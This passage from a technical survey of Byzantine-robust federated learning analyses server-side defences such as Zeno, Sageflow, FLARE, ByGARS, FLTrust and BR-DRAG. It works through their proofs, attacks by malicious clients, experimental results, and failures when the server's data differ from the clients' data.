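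The middle term shows what it costs to overestimate the number of faulty clients. If $b = q$, it equals $\gamma V/(m-q)$, which is the noise from averaging all the honest gradients. With 20 clients and 12 of them faulty, setting $b$ to 16 rather than 12 makes this term 20 times larger. More rounds of training do not remove it. Over $T$ rounds with a suitably small learning rate, the average squared gradient is at most of order

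$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + R$$

and only the first part shrinks with $T$. When Xie and colleagues say that Zeno converges as fast as training without faults, this applies to the first part. To reduce the second, the server needs more honest clients, a better estimate of $q$, or less noisy gradients.

The proof has a gap because it averages over possible test examples as if the kept gradients did not depend on them, when the server used those examples to decide which gradients to keep. Drawing the examples late makes each individual gradient independent of them, but selection still makes the kept gradients depend on them.

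A small example shows that this matters. Suppose half of all examples are $+1$ and half are $-1$, and the loss of model $x$ on example $z$ is $(x-z)^2/2$. The best model is $x = 0$, with a true loss of 0.5, and training has already reached it. One honest client averages its gradient over 100 examples and sends a value close to zero. Two malicious clients send $-10$ and $10$, which with $\gamma = 0.1$ would move the model to $1$ and $-1$. The server draws a single test example. If it is $+1$, the step to $1$ lowers the test loss from 0.5 to 0 and scores 0.45 after the penalty (with $\rho = 0.0005$ as before), while the honest gradient scores less than 0.1. With $b = 2$, the server keeps only the gradient $-10$ and moves the model to $1$, where the true loss is 1. If the example is $-1$, the other malicious gradient scores highest and the model moves to $-1$, where the true loss is also 1.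 The true loss therefore always rises by 0.5, although the theorem limits the expected rise to about 0.001.

The attackers did not have to predict the test example, because between them they covered both possibilities. Xie and colleagues conclude from their theorem that one test example per round is enough in theory, and that a larger batch does not affect the rate of convergence. Neither conclusion is safe against attackers who do this. A larger batch helps because it would contain both kinds of example in nearly equal numbers, so both malicious steps would fail.

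The choice of $\rho$ is a smaller problem. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a non-convex loss calls for a larger $\rho$, which makes the score less sensitive to the loss, and they recommend a small value in practice. Their experiments use a value corresponding to $\beta = 0.1$, so the theorem covers them only if the loss's curvature never falls below −0.1, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a neural network.

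### Zeno on CIFAR-10

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno by training a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Each client computed its gradient on 100 random images per round, so the data were IID, and the server drew four test images. They made either 8 or 12 clients faulty, repeated each run ten times, and compared Zeno with plain averaging, the median and Krum. Krum's formula allows for at most 8 faulty clients among 20, so they could not adjust it for 12.

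With no faulty clients and $b = 4$, Zeno learned as fast as plain averaging. They then tried two kinds of fault:

- In label-flipping, faulty clients trained on reversed labels. With 8 faulty clients Zeno did about as well as Krum, and with 12 it did much better than all the other rules.
- In sign-flipping, which the paper calls "bit-flipping", faulty clients sent the negative of a gradient, and all of them sent the same one. With 12 faulty clients, Zeno was the only rule whose training did not diverge.

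The model trained with Zeno learned more slowly with faults than without them, but it kept learning. These results support the main claim that a few clean examples can replace an honest majority, at least for faults like these. Zeno also worked with a single test image per round, and larger test batches helped only a little. This is consistent with the example of the hedging attackers, because the faulty clients here did not try to exploit the random choice of test images.

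The faults were fairly mild, however. With 8 of 20 clients flipping signs, plain averaging also did well. The eight reversed gradients cancel eight of the twelve honest ones, so the average is about a fifth of the true gradient, and training is slower but still moves in the right direction. With 12 faulty clients, the average changes sign and training increases the loss. Xie and colleagues note that averaging would also fail with 8 faulty clients if they enlarged their gradients. None of the faulty clients in these tests tried to pass Zeno's check, for example by sending the −0.1 from the worked example, which harms the model but ranks above other faulty gradients.

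### Adding a check on the model's confidence

A high loss on the server's data can mean that a client is malicious, or only that its data are unusual. *Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) added a second measurement to distinguish the two cases. It also handles clients that respond late, but its defence against malicious clients has two parts that can be used on their own.

For each client's model, the server computes the entropy of the predictions on its own examples. If the model assigns probability $P_q$ to class $q$, the entropy for that example is

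$$-\sum_{q} P_q \log P_q$$

It is zero when the model is certain of one class and reaches its maximum, $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ for ten classes, when the model considers all classes equally likely. The server discards models whose average entropy is above a threshold. It then averages the rest, giving client $k$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{n_k}{F_k^{\,\delta}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples the client holds, $F_k$ is its model's loss on the server's data, and $\delta$ sets how strongly the loss counts. With $\delta = 1$, a model with twice the loss gets half the weight. Unlike Zeno, this requires no estimate of the number of malicious clients, though the server must choose the threshold.

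Entropy and loss detect different attacks. In one experiment, malicious clients multiplied their model's parameters by −0.1. The resulting models guessed almost randomly, so their entropy was high, but early in training their loss was no higher than that of honest models. A plausible explanation is that each client had data from only two of the ten classes. A model that has seen only two classes can be confidently wrong about the other eight, which can raise its loss above the roughly 2.3 of an even guess among ten classes. In a second experiment, malicious clients trained on false labels. Their models were as confident as the honest ones, so entropy could not identify them, but their losses were higher.

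Park and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, of which 20 took part in each round and a fifth of those were malicious. Against the −0.1 attack on CIFAR-10, Sageflow reached 65.47% accuracy and the geometric median 16.43%. Plain averaging and a filter based only on the change in loss, adapted from Zeno++ (a successor to Zeno for clients that report at different times), both reached 10.00%, which is no better than chance. Sageflow's advantage depended on the attack. When clients trained on false labels, the geometric median was slightly more accurate than Sageflow (65.02% vs. 64.46%). The loss filter was nearly as good as Sageflow against a scaled backdoor attack, which greatly increases the loss. The attack succeeded on 3.07% of inputs with the trigger under the loss filter and 2.14% under Sageflow.

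The server's data in these tests were close to ideal. Park and colleagues took a random 2% of the training set, though they call it "public data". For CIFAR-10, this gave the server 1,000 correctly labelled images from all ten classes, while each client had 490 images from two classes. Their main comparison does not include a model trained on the server's 1,000 images alone, so it does not show how much of the 65% could have been reached without the clients.

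*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) tested Sageflow with server data that differed from the clients' data. The server held SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, while the clients held handwritten digits. Compared with training without malicious clients, Sageflow lost between 0.38 and 9.47 percentage points on MNIST, depending on the attack and setting, and between 1.32 and 21.06 points on USPS, which contains digits from postal envelopes. The benchmark gives no Sageflow results for CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, presumably because data labelled with digits can't be used to measure the loss of a model that classifies other things.

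### Comparing what happens inside the models

An attacker who plants a backdoor can keep its update close to the honest ones by penalising the distance during training. But two models with similar parameters can still process an image differently. *FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) looks for that difference in the output of the penultimate layer, the list of numbers a network computes just before it chooses a class.

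The server feeds the same ten or so images to every client's model and records these numbers. For each pair of clients, it measures how far apart the two sets of records are, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity within each set to the similarity between the sets. Each client's model then "votes" for the half of the other models closest to it. If client $i$ receives $c_i$ votes, its update gets the weight

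$$\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_k e^{c_k}}$$

The exponential makes the weights very uneven. A client with five more votes than another has about 148 times its weight.

Wang and colleagues chose votes over average distances because colluding clients could make their models nearly identical and so appear close to the group on average. But votes work only if most clients are honest. FLARE's server uses its images to get a response from each model, but the images don't show which response is right, so they don't help against a malicious majority. With 20 clients, backdoor attacks almost never succeeded when fewer than 30% of clients were malicious, but above that level malicious clients became hard to detect.

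Within that limit, FLARE did well. The tests used ten clients, one of them malicious, and a backdoor triggered by a natural feature of the image, such as stripes on a garment. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 56.7% of the targeted images with plain averaging, 85.0% with the median, 20.3% with FLTrust and none with FLARE. Accuracy on ordinary images was somewhat lower with FLARE, at 65.2% compared with 68.0% for averaging. Wang and colleagues attribute this to losing what the model could have learned from the malicious client's clean data. They also tried an attacker who knew about FLARE and trained its model to produce ordinary-looking numbers in the penultimate layer. This attacker escaped detection in two of the rounds, but its backdoor did not work in those rounds either. The result is encouraging, although a single attacker of this kind is easier to stop than a group that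 also votes for its own members.

The comparison with FLTrust calls for some caution because the server held only ten images, all from one class. On a dataset of tissue images, FLTrust's accuracy fell to about 11% under untargeted attacks, while FLARE's stayed above 76%. Wang and colleagues suggest that FLTrust's similarity measure stops being meaningful in very large models. If FLTrust had to compute its server update from those ten images, the skewed sample is at least as likely to explain its low accuracy.

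### What the tests cost

In all of these methods, the server runs clients' models on its own examples, so a natural unit of computation is one pass of one example through one model. The table gives the number of passes per round for 100 clients, based on the number of server examples each method used in the experiments above.

| Method | Server examples | Labels | Passes per round | Other work per round |
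|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate-based or loss-based rejection | 100 | Yes | 10,100 | About 100 extra runs of the aggregation rule |
| Zeno | 4 | Yes | 404 | Ranking the scores |
| Sageflow | 1,000 | For the loss, not the entropy | 100,000 | None of note |
| FLARE | 10 | Only to train the initial model | 1,000 | 4,950 comparisons between pairs of clients |

Zeno needs by far the least computation. With 20 clients, Xie and colleagues count 84 passes for Zeno and 190 distance calculations for Krum, which compares every pair of clients. They treat a pass and a distance calculation as equal amounts of work because both grow with the number of parameters. This understates Zeno's computation for image networks, which use each parameter many times in a single pass. Even so, the server does less work than one client, which computes a gradient on 100 images. If the server used a larger test batch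 to guard against hedging attackers, its computation would grow in proportion, and with 100 test examples it would need as many passes as leave-one-out rejection.

The number of comparisons FLARE makes grows with the square of the number of clients. Wang and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per run with 10 clients and 28.3 seconds with 50, which is manageable for a group of hospitals but less so for thousands of phones. Sageflow's computation grows only in proportion to the number of clients. Park and colleagues used 1,000 examples but report that 500 are enough.

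## Scoring updates by comparing their direction with the server's own

A server can compute one gradient on its own data and compare every client's update with it, rather than run a separate test of each client's model on that data. Each comparison takes a single inner product, which requires far less computation than running a neural network on even one image. Zeno++, ByGARS and FLTrust all work this way, though they use the result differently.

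### From Zeno's loss test to an inner product

Xie and colleagues designed Zeno++ for asynchronous training, where the server applies each client's gradient as soon as it arrives. The server then has no batch of gradients to rank, so it accepts or rejects each one by a fixed threshold. To save computation, it also replaces Zeno's score with an approximation. For a small step, the loss changes roughly in proportion to its slope:

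$$f(x-\gamma u) \approx f(x) - \gamma\langle \nabla f(x), u\rangle$$

Substituting this into Zeno's score cancels $f(x)$ and leaves

$$\text{Score}(u) \approx \gamma\langle v, u\rangle - \rho\|u\|^2, \qquad v = \nabla f(x)$$

The server computes $v$ on its own data and can reuse it for many gradients. In the experiments, it refreshed $v$ once every ten updates.

If the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most $L$, the approximation is off by at most $L\gamma^2\|u\|^2/2$, which is small for short gradients but can be very large for long ones. In the one-parameter example used for Zeno, the malicious gradient of 100 scored −35, but the approximation gives it $20 - 5 = 15$, far above the honest gradient's 0.398. This happens because the approximation assumes the loss keeps falling at the same slope, when the step actually overshoots the minimum.

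Zeno++ avoids this by rescaling each gradient to the length of $v$ before scoring it. The gradient of 100 becomes 2, identical to the honest one, and does no harm. Rescaling also simplifies the test. The server accepts a gradient if its score is at least $-\gamma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Since $u$ and $v$ now have the same length, this is equivalent to

$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2}$$

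where $\theta$ is the angle between them. A test of the loss has become a test of direction.

With the experiments' settings ($\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.1$), the threshold is −0.08 when $v$ has length 1, so the server accepts almost any gradient that does not point away from $v$. When $v$ is shorter than about 0.31, the threshold is below −1, so the server accepts every gradient, even one pointing exactly opposite to $v$, after shrinking it to the length of $v$.

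Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and 2,500 images on the server. Malicious clients sent their gradient multiplied by −10. With four malicious clients, the model learned only slightly more slowly than an undefended model that was not attacked. With eight, it learned more slowly still but did much better than a model trained on the server's images alone. However, the server rejected about half of the honest gradients. The threshold cannot exceed 0.02 with these settings, so those gradients must have had a cosine below 0.02 with the server's. Direction can evidently be a very noisy signal even when clients have IID data, although these clients often worked from an outdated copy of the model.

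The convergence theorem adds little to these results. It bounds the average squared gradient by the sum of two terms, only the first of which shrinks with training. Xie and colleagues conclude that the second term vanishes as the learning rate $\gamma$ shrinks, but their conditions then require $\rho/\gamma$ to grow without limit, and no gradient can pass the cosine test once that ratio is large enough. If any gradients are to pass, the proof leaves a second term of at least $V/2$, where $V$ is the largest squared gradient that the assumptions allow. The theorem can therefore at best halve the bound of $V$ that the assumptions already guarantee.

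### Turning agreement into a reputation

Zeno++ has no memory of what a client sent before. In *ByGARS*, the server keeps a reputation $q_j$ for each client $j$, starting at zero. In the faster of the two versions, ByGARS++, the server receives the gradients $h_j$, computes its own gradient $v$, and makes two changes:

$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma\sum_j q_j h_j, \qquad q_j \leftarrow (1-a)\,q_j + a\,\langle h_j, v\rangle$$

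The reputation is thus a running average of the inner products, and $a$ sets how quickly older ones lose weight. In the slower version, the server takes a trial step, adjusts the reputations to reduce the loss on its auxiliary dataset, and may repeat this several times before taking the real step.

Reputations can be negative, in which case the server subtracts the client's gradient. Suppose the true gradient is $g$ and a client always sends $-2g$. Its reputation settles near $-2\|g\|^2$, so it contributes $4\|g\|^2 g$ to the sum. This contribution points in the correct direction and is four times as large as an honest client's, which is $\|g\|^2 g$. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with eight clients and 250 auxiliary images, both versions reached about their normal accuracy even when all eight clients flipped the signs of their gradients. A defence that discarded malicious gradients could have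 learned only from the server's images.

This works only while attackers are predictable. The convergence proof, which also requires a strongly convex loss, assumes that each malicious client multiplies an honest gradient by a random number whose distribution never changes. A client could instead build up a good reputation and then start sending the reversed gradient $-g$. With $a = 0.1$ and gradients of constant length, the server would add seven reversed gradients before the reputation turned negative, and the client could then switch back. None of the experiments included this kind of switching.

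The ByGARS experiments included a subtle attack called LIE, in which malicious clients send the average honest gradient plus a small, carefully chosen perturbation. When half of the clients did this, ByGARS++ failed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the slower version, ByGARS, lost some accuracy. Under this attack, ByGARS gave all clients almost the same reputation, presumably because the malicious gradients still pointed in roughly the right direction.

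### How FLTrust combines the updates

FLTrust uses only the current round. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and a client's score does not depend on its past behaviour. Each round has four steps:

1. The server trains the current model on its root dataset for as many steps as a client does. The resulting change is the server update $g_0$.
2. It gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score, which is the cosine similarity with $g_0$, or zero if that is negative:
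$$TS_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$
3. It rescales each update to the length of the server update:
$$\bar g_i = \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and adds the result to the model after multiplying it by a learning rate $\alpha$:
$$g = \frac{\sum_i TS_i\, \bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$$

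Suppose the model has two parameters, the server update is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, and three clients send the updates below.

| Client's update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 84% |
| (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |
| (40, −20) | 0.18 | 0.18 | (4.47, −2.24) | 16% |

The weighted average is about $(4.07, 2.18)$, which is close to the first client's update. A plain mean would be $(4.67, -19)$, because the two long updates would dominate it. The trust score removes the update that points backwards, and rescaling limits the influence of the third, which is long and whose direction only partly matches the server's.

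Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to be honest, so lengthening them reduces the influence of malicious ones.

Because each score is divided by the total trust, an attacker's influence depends on how its score compares with the honest clients' scores, which may be low. If honest clients score only 0.05 each, a malicious update at 45 degrees to the server update scores 0.71 and has about as much weight as 14 honest updates combined.

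The server does little extra work. In the main experiments, it trained on one batch of 32 or 64 root examples per round and then computed one cosine similarity per client.

### FLTrust's results against standard attacks

Cao and colleagues used six test settings. Two split the MNIST digits among clients, one IID and one non-IID. The others used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CH-MNIST (tissue images), and movement data from the smartphones of 30 people. By default, 20% of clients were malicious and the server held 100 root examples, drawn at random from the same data as the clients' examples. There were 100 clients, except for the tissue images (40) and the phone data (30, one per person).

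The table gives the test error on CIFAR-10 with non-IID clients. For the scaling attack, it also gives the share of trigger-stamped images that received the attacker's label. An error of 0.90 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Label-flipping | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
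| Tuned to Krum | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Tuned to trimmed mean | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Scaling (test error) | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Scaling (backdoor success) | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |
| Tuned to FLTrust | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Under the attack designed against it, FLTrust had an error of 0.20. Trimmed mean had an error of 0.69 under the same attack, and FedAvg had an error of 0.16 with no attack. In all six settings, no untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error more than 0.04 above that of unattacked FedAvg, and backdoors succeeded on at most 3% of targeted inputs.

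FLTrust's advantage over the older rules is probably due in part to the slow training schedule, with one step per round for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds. The schedule does not explain how FLTrust stayed close to the unattacked model on the same schedule.

The results also depend on how closely the root data resemble the clients' data. When Cao and colleagues skewed the root dataset heavily towards one class, the defence failed.

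### What each part of FLTrust contributes

Cao and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. They used MNIST-0.5, a non-IID split of MNIST in which clients form ten groups and about half of the images of each digit go to one group. The table gives the test error.

| Version | No attack | Label-flipping | Tuned to Krum | Tuned to trimmed mean | Scaling | Tuned to FLTrust |
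|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root data only, no clients | 0.21 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Server update included in the average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

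Training on the 100 root examples alone gave an error of 0.21, about four times FLTrust's, so in practice FLTrust does better than ignoring the clients. Cao and colleagues varied the number of root examples from 50 to 500 and found that 100 was enough, with more helping only slightly.

FLTrust must clip negative scores, even without an attack, whereas ByGARS benefits from them. This is probably because FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores and ByGARS does not. In the two-parameter example, the unclipped scores of 0.96, −1 and 0.18 add up to 0.14. Dividing by this would give an aggregate of about $(55, 47)$, 14 times as long as the server update. A few more reversed updates would make the sum negative and point the step in the opposite direction.

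Rescaling mattered only against the scaling attack, the one attack here that relies on sending very long updates. Lengthening short updates made little difference, since the error was at most 0.01 higher when the server rescaled only updates longer than its own.

Including the server update in the average, with a trust score of 1, raised the error slightly in most columns and to 0.94 in the last. Cao and colleagues explain that the server update, which is based on a small root dataset, then takes weight away from honest clients. This could explain the slight increases, but hardly an error of 0.94, since using the root data alone gave an error of 0.21.

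### How strong was the attack on FLTrust?

The attack tuned to FLTrust applies the optimisation framework of Fang and colleagues to FLTrust's aggregation rule. The attacker knows the server update and every honest update. Because the server rescales every client update, only the directions of the malicious updates matter.

Finding the best directions exactly is impractical, so the attacker searches by trial and error. Starting from the attack tuned to trimmed mean, the attacker perturbs one malicious update in a random direction, measures how much this changes the damage, and adjusts the update accordingly. This is repeated 100 times for each malicious client. Cao and colleagues report that the search converges, but 100 random directions are very few for image networks with more than 100,000 parameters. With the default settings, FLTrust's error under this attack was the same, to two decimal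 places, as under the starting attack in all six test cases. The search did make a large difference when the root data were heavily skewed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and later researchers have looked for them.

FLTrust kept errors similar to those of unattacked FedAvg with up to about 40% malicious clients on the phone data and 60% on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Cao and colleagues summarise the range as 40–60%. They also report 90% for MNIST-0.5, but their comparison across datasets gives only "over 40%" for the same split, so the 40–60% range is safer to use.

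### Why the convergence proof does not work

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem for any number of malicious clients. It assumes that the true loss $F$ is strongly convex, with curvature between $\mu$ and $L$, that all clients and the server draw their data from the same distribution, and that clients take one step per round. The image networks do not meet the first condition, and most of the experiments do not meet the second. The theorem bounds the distance from the optimum $w^*$ after $t$ rounds by

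$$\|w^t-w^*\| \le r^t\,\|w^0-w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{1-r}$$

$$r = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure the sampling error of the root data. Both are of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $N_A$ the number of root examples.

If $r$ were below 1, the first term would vanish with training and the second would remain as an error floor. That floor shrinks with more root data and grows with the number of parameters, but honest clients do not lower it. Like Cao and Lai's weaker bound, this bound would be no better than a guarantee for training on the server's data alone.

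In fact, $r$ is never below 1. The problem begins with a lemma in the appendix, which treats $g$ and $g_0$ as gradients and bounds the error of the aggregate:

$$\|g-\nabla F\| \le 3\,\|g_0-\nabla F\| + 2\,\|\nabla F\|$$

If the root data are perfect, then $g_0 = \nabla F$ and the first term is zero. The lemma still allows an error of $2\|\nabla F\|$, so the aggregate could be $-\nabla F$, which would move the model in the direction of steepest ascent.

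The theorem needs each round to bring the model closer to the optimum. Let $D$ be the current distance from it. The gradient is at most $LD$ long, so even a perfect gradient step leaves a distance of at least $(1-\alpha L)D$. The error that the lemma allows can add up to $2\alpha LD$. The best bound that this argument can give is therefore

$$(1-\alpha L)D + 2\alpha L D = (1+\alpha L)D$$

which is larger than $D$ for every positive learning rate. With the learning rate in the proof, $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, $r$ is at least 1.10 when $\mu/L = 0.1$ and at least 1.87 when $\mu = L$.

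A tighter lemma would not be enough. Accepted updates have the same length as $g_0$ and point less than 90 degrees away from it, so $\sqrt 2$ could replace the 2 in the lemma, but $\sqrt 2$ is still greater than 1.

Convergence itself can also fail if every client is malicious. Let $F(w) = \|w\|^2/2$, so the optimum is zero, the gradient at $w$ is $w$ itself, and the proof's learning rate is 0.5. Give the server the exact gradient, and let every client send the same vector almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of 0.01. Each trust score is only 0.01, but dividing by the total restores the full weight, so the server takes a full-length step almost sideways. The squared distance from the optimum is multiplied by

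$$1 - 2(0.5)(0.01) + 0.5^2 = 1.24$$

The model therefore moves about 11% further from the optimum in each round, despite perfect root data.

One good client can prevent this. If one client in ten sends the exact gradient, and so has a trust score of 1, the distance in this example shrinks by at least 12% per round, whatever the other nine send. So FLTrust depends on honest clients whose updates agree well with the server's. If honest clients score low, as the cosines in the Zeno++ experiment suggest they can, attackers have more influence.

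### Bending updates towards the server's

FLTrust discards an honest update if unusual data make it point away from the server's. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, proposed bending such updates instead. In their method, BR-DRAG, the server first rescales each update to the length of the server update, as FLTrust does. It then mixes in some of the server update, with a larger share for clients that disagree more:

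$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\bar g_i + \lambda_i\, g_0, \qquad \lambda_i = c\,(1-\cos\theta_i)$$

Finally, it takes a plain average of the results. With $c = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, an update that points in the same direction as the server's stays unchanged, one at right angles becomes an equal mix of the two, and one in the opposite direction is replaced by the server update. In the two-parameter example, the three updates become about $(3.98, 3.02)$, $(3, 4)$ and $(3.87, 0.32)$, and their average is $(3.62, 2.45)$. This average is closer to the server's direction than FLTrust's aggregate is (cosine 0.95 versus 0.91).

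The mixing closes the gap that the sideways attackers exploited. With $c = 0.5$, the part of $v_i$ that points along the server update is

$$\frac{1+\cos^2\theta_i}{2}\,\|g_0\|$$

This is at least half the length of the server update, whatever the client sends. In the example with $F(w) = \|w\|^2/2$, the model would therefore approach the optimum even if every client were malicious.

However, BR-DRAG achieves this by training partly on the root data. If the clients' cosines average 0.1, the server update makes up 45% of the mix. The root dataset has 3,000 examples by default, compared with 100 in FLTrust's experiments. Xiao and colleagues do not compare BR-DRAG with a model trained on those 3,000 examples alone, so it is unclear how much the clients contribute.

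The tests used 40 clients, of which ten took part in each round and trained for five steps. With 30% of clients malicious and flipping the signs of their updates on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG's accuracy was 13.4% and 9.8% higher than FLTrust's in the two non-IID splits. With 60% malicious clients, the model trained with BR-DRAG kept learning, while two defences based on the geometric median deteriorated severely. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, BR-DRAG was also more stable than the other defences under two attacks that keep malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. None of the attacks was tuned to BR-DRAG. The server's extra computation took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as a client's training on equally fast hardware.

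Xiao and colleagues prove convergence for non-convex losses and any share of malicious clients. But their conditions on $c$ depend on how many selected clients are malicious and on the cosines of their updates, and the server does not know which clients are malicious. Under the simpler of the two sets of conditions, $c = 0.5$ is correct only if every malicious update points exactly opposite to the server's.

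The comparison with FLTrust is also doubtful. Xiao and colleagues give the baseline's formula as

$$\max(0, \cos\theta_i)\,\|g_i\|\,\frac{g_0}{\|g_0\|}$$

This formula keeps the client's length and uses the server's direction, the reverse of what FLTrust does. If the experiments followed it, the clients contributed no direction of their own, and attackers could enlarge their updates freely. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues replaced BR-DRAG's mixing with FLTrust's trust scores, and the original BR-DRAG did better. But this hybrid does not divide by the total trust, so its steps are shorter than FLTrust's. In the two-parameter example, it would produce $(1.55, 0.83)$ instead of $(4.07, 2.18)$. Shorter steps can slow training even when no client is malicious.

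## When the server's data differ from the clients' data

Every score described so far measures how well an update suits the server's examples. If those examples differ from the clients' data, an honest update can score badly and a harmful one can score well.

A sample is representative if it comes from the same distribution as all the clients' data pooled together. Even a representative sample has sampling error, which shrinks as the server adds examples. Adding more examples from the same source does not correct a mismatch with the clients' data. For example, if the server has records only from adult patients, increasing them from a hundred to ten thousand does not make up for the missing data on children.

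Suppose the data fall into classes, such as the ten digits. Class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the clients' pool and a share $\rho_c$ of the server's source. Let $G_c$ be the average gradient on the clients' examples of that class and $H_c$ the average on the server's. With unlimited examples, the server's gradient would still differ from the pool's by

$$\sum_c (\rho_c-\pi_c)\,G_c + \sum_c \rho_c\,(H_c-G_c)$$

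A mismatch can take four forms:

- Missing classes: the clients have examples of a class and the server has none, so $\rho_c = 0$.
- Skewed proportions: the server has every class, but some are too common and others too rare.
- Different sources: the server's examples of a class look different from the clients', as printed digits differ from handwritten ones.
- Wrong labels: the examples are genuine, but their labels teach the model the wrong answer.

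Missing classes and skewed proportions affect the first sum, while different sources and wrong labels affect the second. The "classes" can also be groups of people. For example, a medical sample may contain every diagnosis but no child patients.

### An honest update that scores near zero

Suppose ten honest hospitals with equal numbers of patients train a shared model to find fractures in X-rays. Nine treat only adults, and the tenth treats only children, whose bones have growth plates that can look like fractures. For simplicity, the model has two parameters, one that matters for all patients and one that matters only for children. In one round, each adult hospital sends the update $(1, 0)$ and the children's hospital sends $(0.1, 1)$.

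If the server's sample contains only adults, the server update is also $(1, 0)$. FLTrust gives each adult hospital a trust score of 1. The children's hospital gets

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+1^2}} \approx 0.10$$

This is 1.1% of the total weight, compared with 10% under plain averaging. The second parameter moves by 0.011 instead of 0.1, so the model learns about children at roughly a ninth of the speed. If the children's data had produced an update of $(-0.1, 1)$, which slightly decreases the first parameter, the score would have been zero and the second parameter would not have moved.

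Zeno would treat this hospital no better. Changing the second parameter does not affect predictions for adults, so the update barely lowers the loss on the server's sample and ranks last. If the server drops any updates in a round, it drops this one, even if there are no attackers.

The server also cannot distinguish the children's hospital from an attacker. A client that sent $(0.1, -1)$, which would make the model worse for children, would get the same trust score of 0.10, because the adult sample contains no information about the second parameter.

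Adding children to the sample helps, but less than one might expect:

| Children in the server's sample | Score of an adult hospital | Score of the children's hospital | Children's hospital's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 2.3% |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 10.0% |

Even when the server's sample has 10% children, exactly as in the pool, the children's hospital gets less than a quarter of its normal weight. The server update follows the majority, and weighting by cosine similarity penalises any client whose update differs from it. Children would have to make up half of the sample to restore the hospital's normal weight. A representative sample is therefore not enough to protect a minority client, and whoever builds the sample would need to know which groups are rare and include extra examples of them.

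The children are harmed, and the hospital that contributed their data receives a model that works poorly for its patients. The provider may not notice. If the error rate stays at 5% for adults but rises from 5% to 30% for children, the overall error rate rises only to 7.5%, and the error rate on the server's adult sample stays at 5%.

### FLTrust with a root dataset dominated by one class

Cao and colleagues tested skewed class proportions by drawing a growing share of FLTrust's 100 root examples from one class and the rest evenly from the others. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 is balanced, and a share of 1.0 leaves out nine classes. The table gives the test error. In the rows with an attack, 20% of clients are malicious.

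| Share of root examples from one class | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.5, no attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| MNIST-0.5, attack tuned to FLTrust | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, attack tuned to FLTrust | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

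FLTrust tolerates a moderate skew. At a share of 0.4, the error under the worst attack was 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.16 in the other five test settings. At 0.6, the worst attack raised the error to between 0.68 and 0.90 in four of the six settings. Without an attack, the error in those four settings was only 0.05 to 0.21, so a provider who tested the system without attackers would have seen little wrong with the root dataset.

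The attack tuned to FLTrust did not always cause the highest error, which also suggests that it was not fully optimised. On IID MNIST at a share of 0.6, it caused an error of 0.12, while the attack tuned to Krum caused 0.89. The rows for the attack tuned to FLTrust therefore probably understate the risk.

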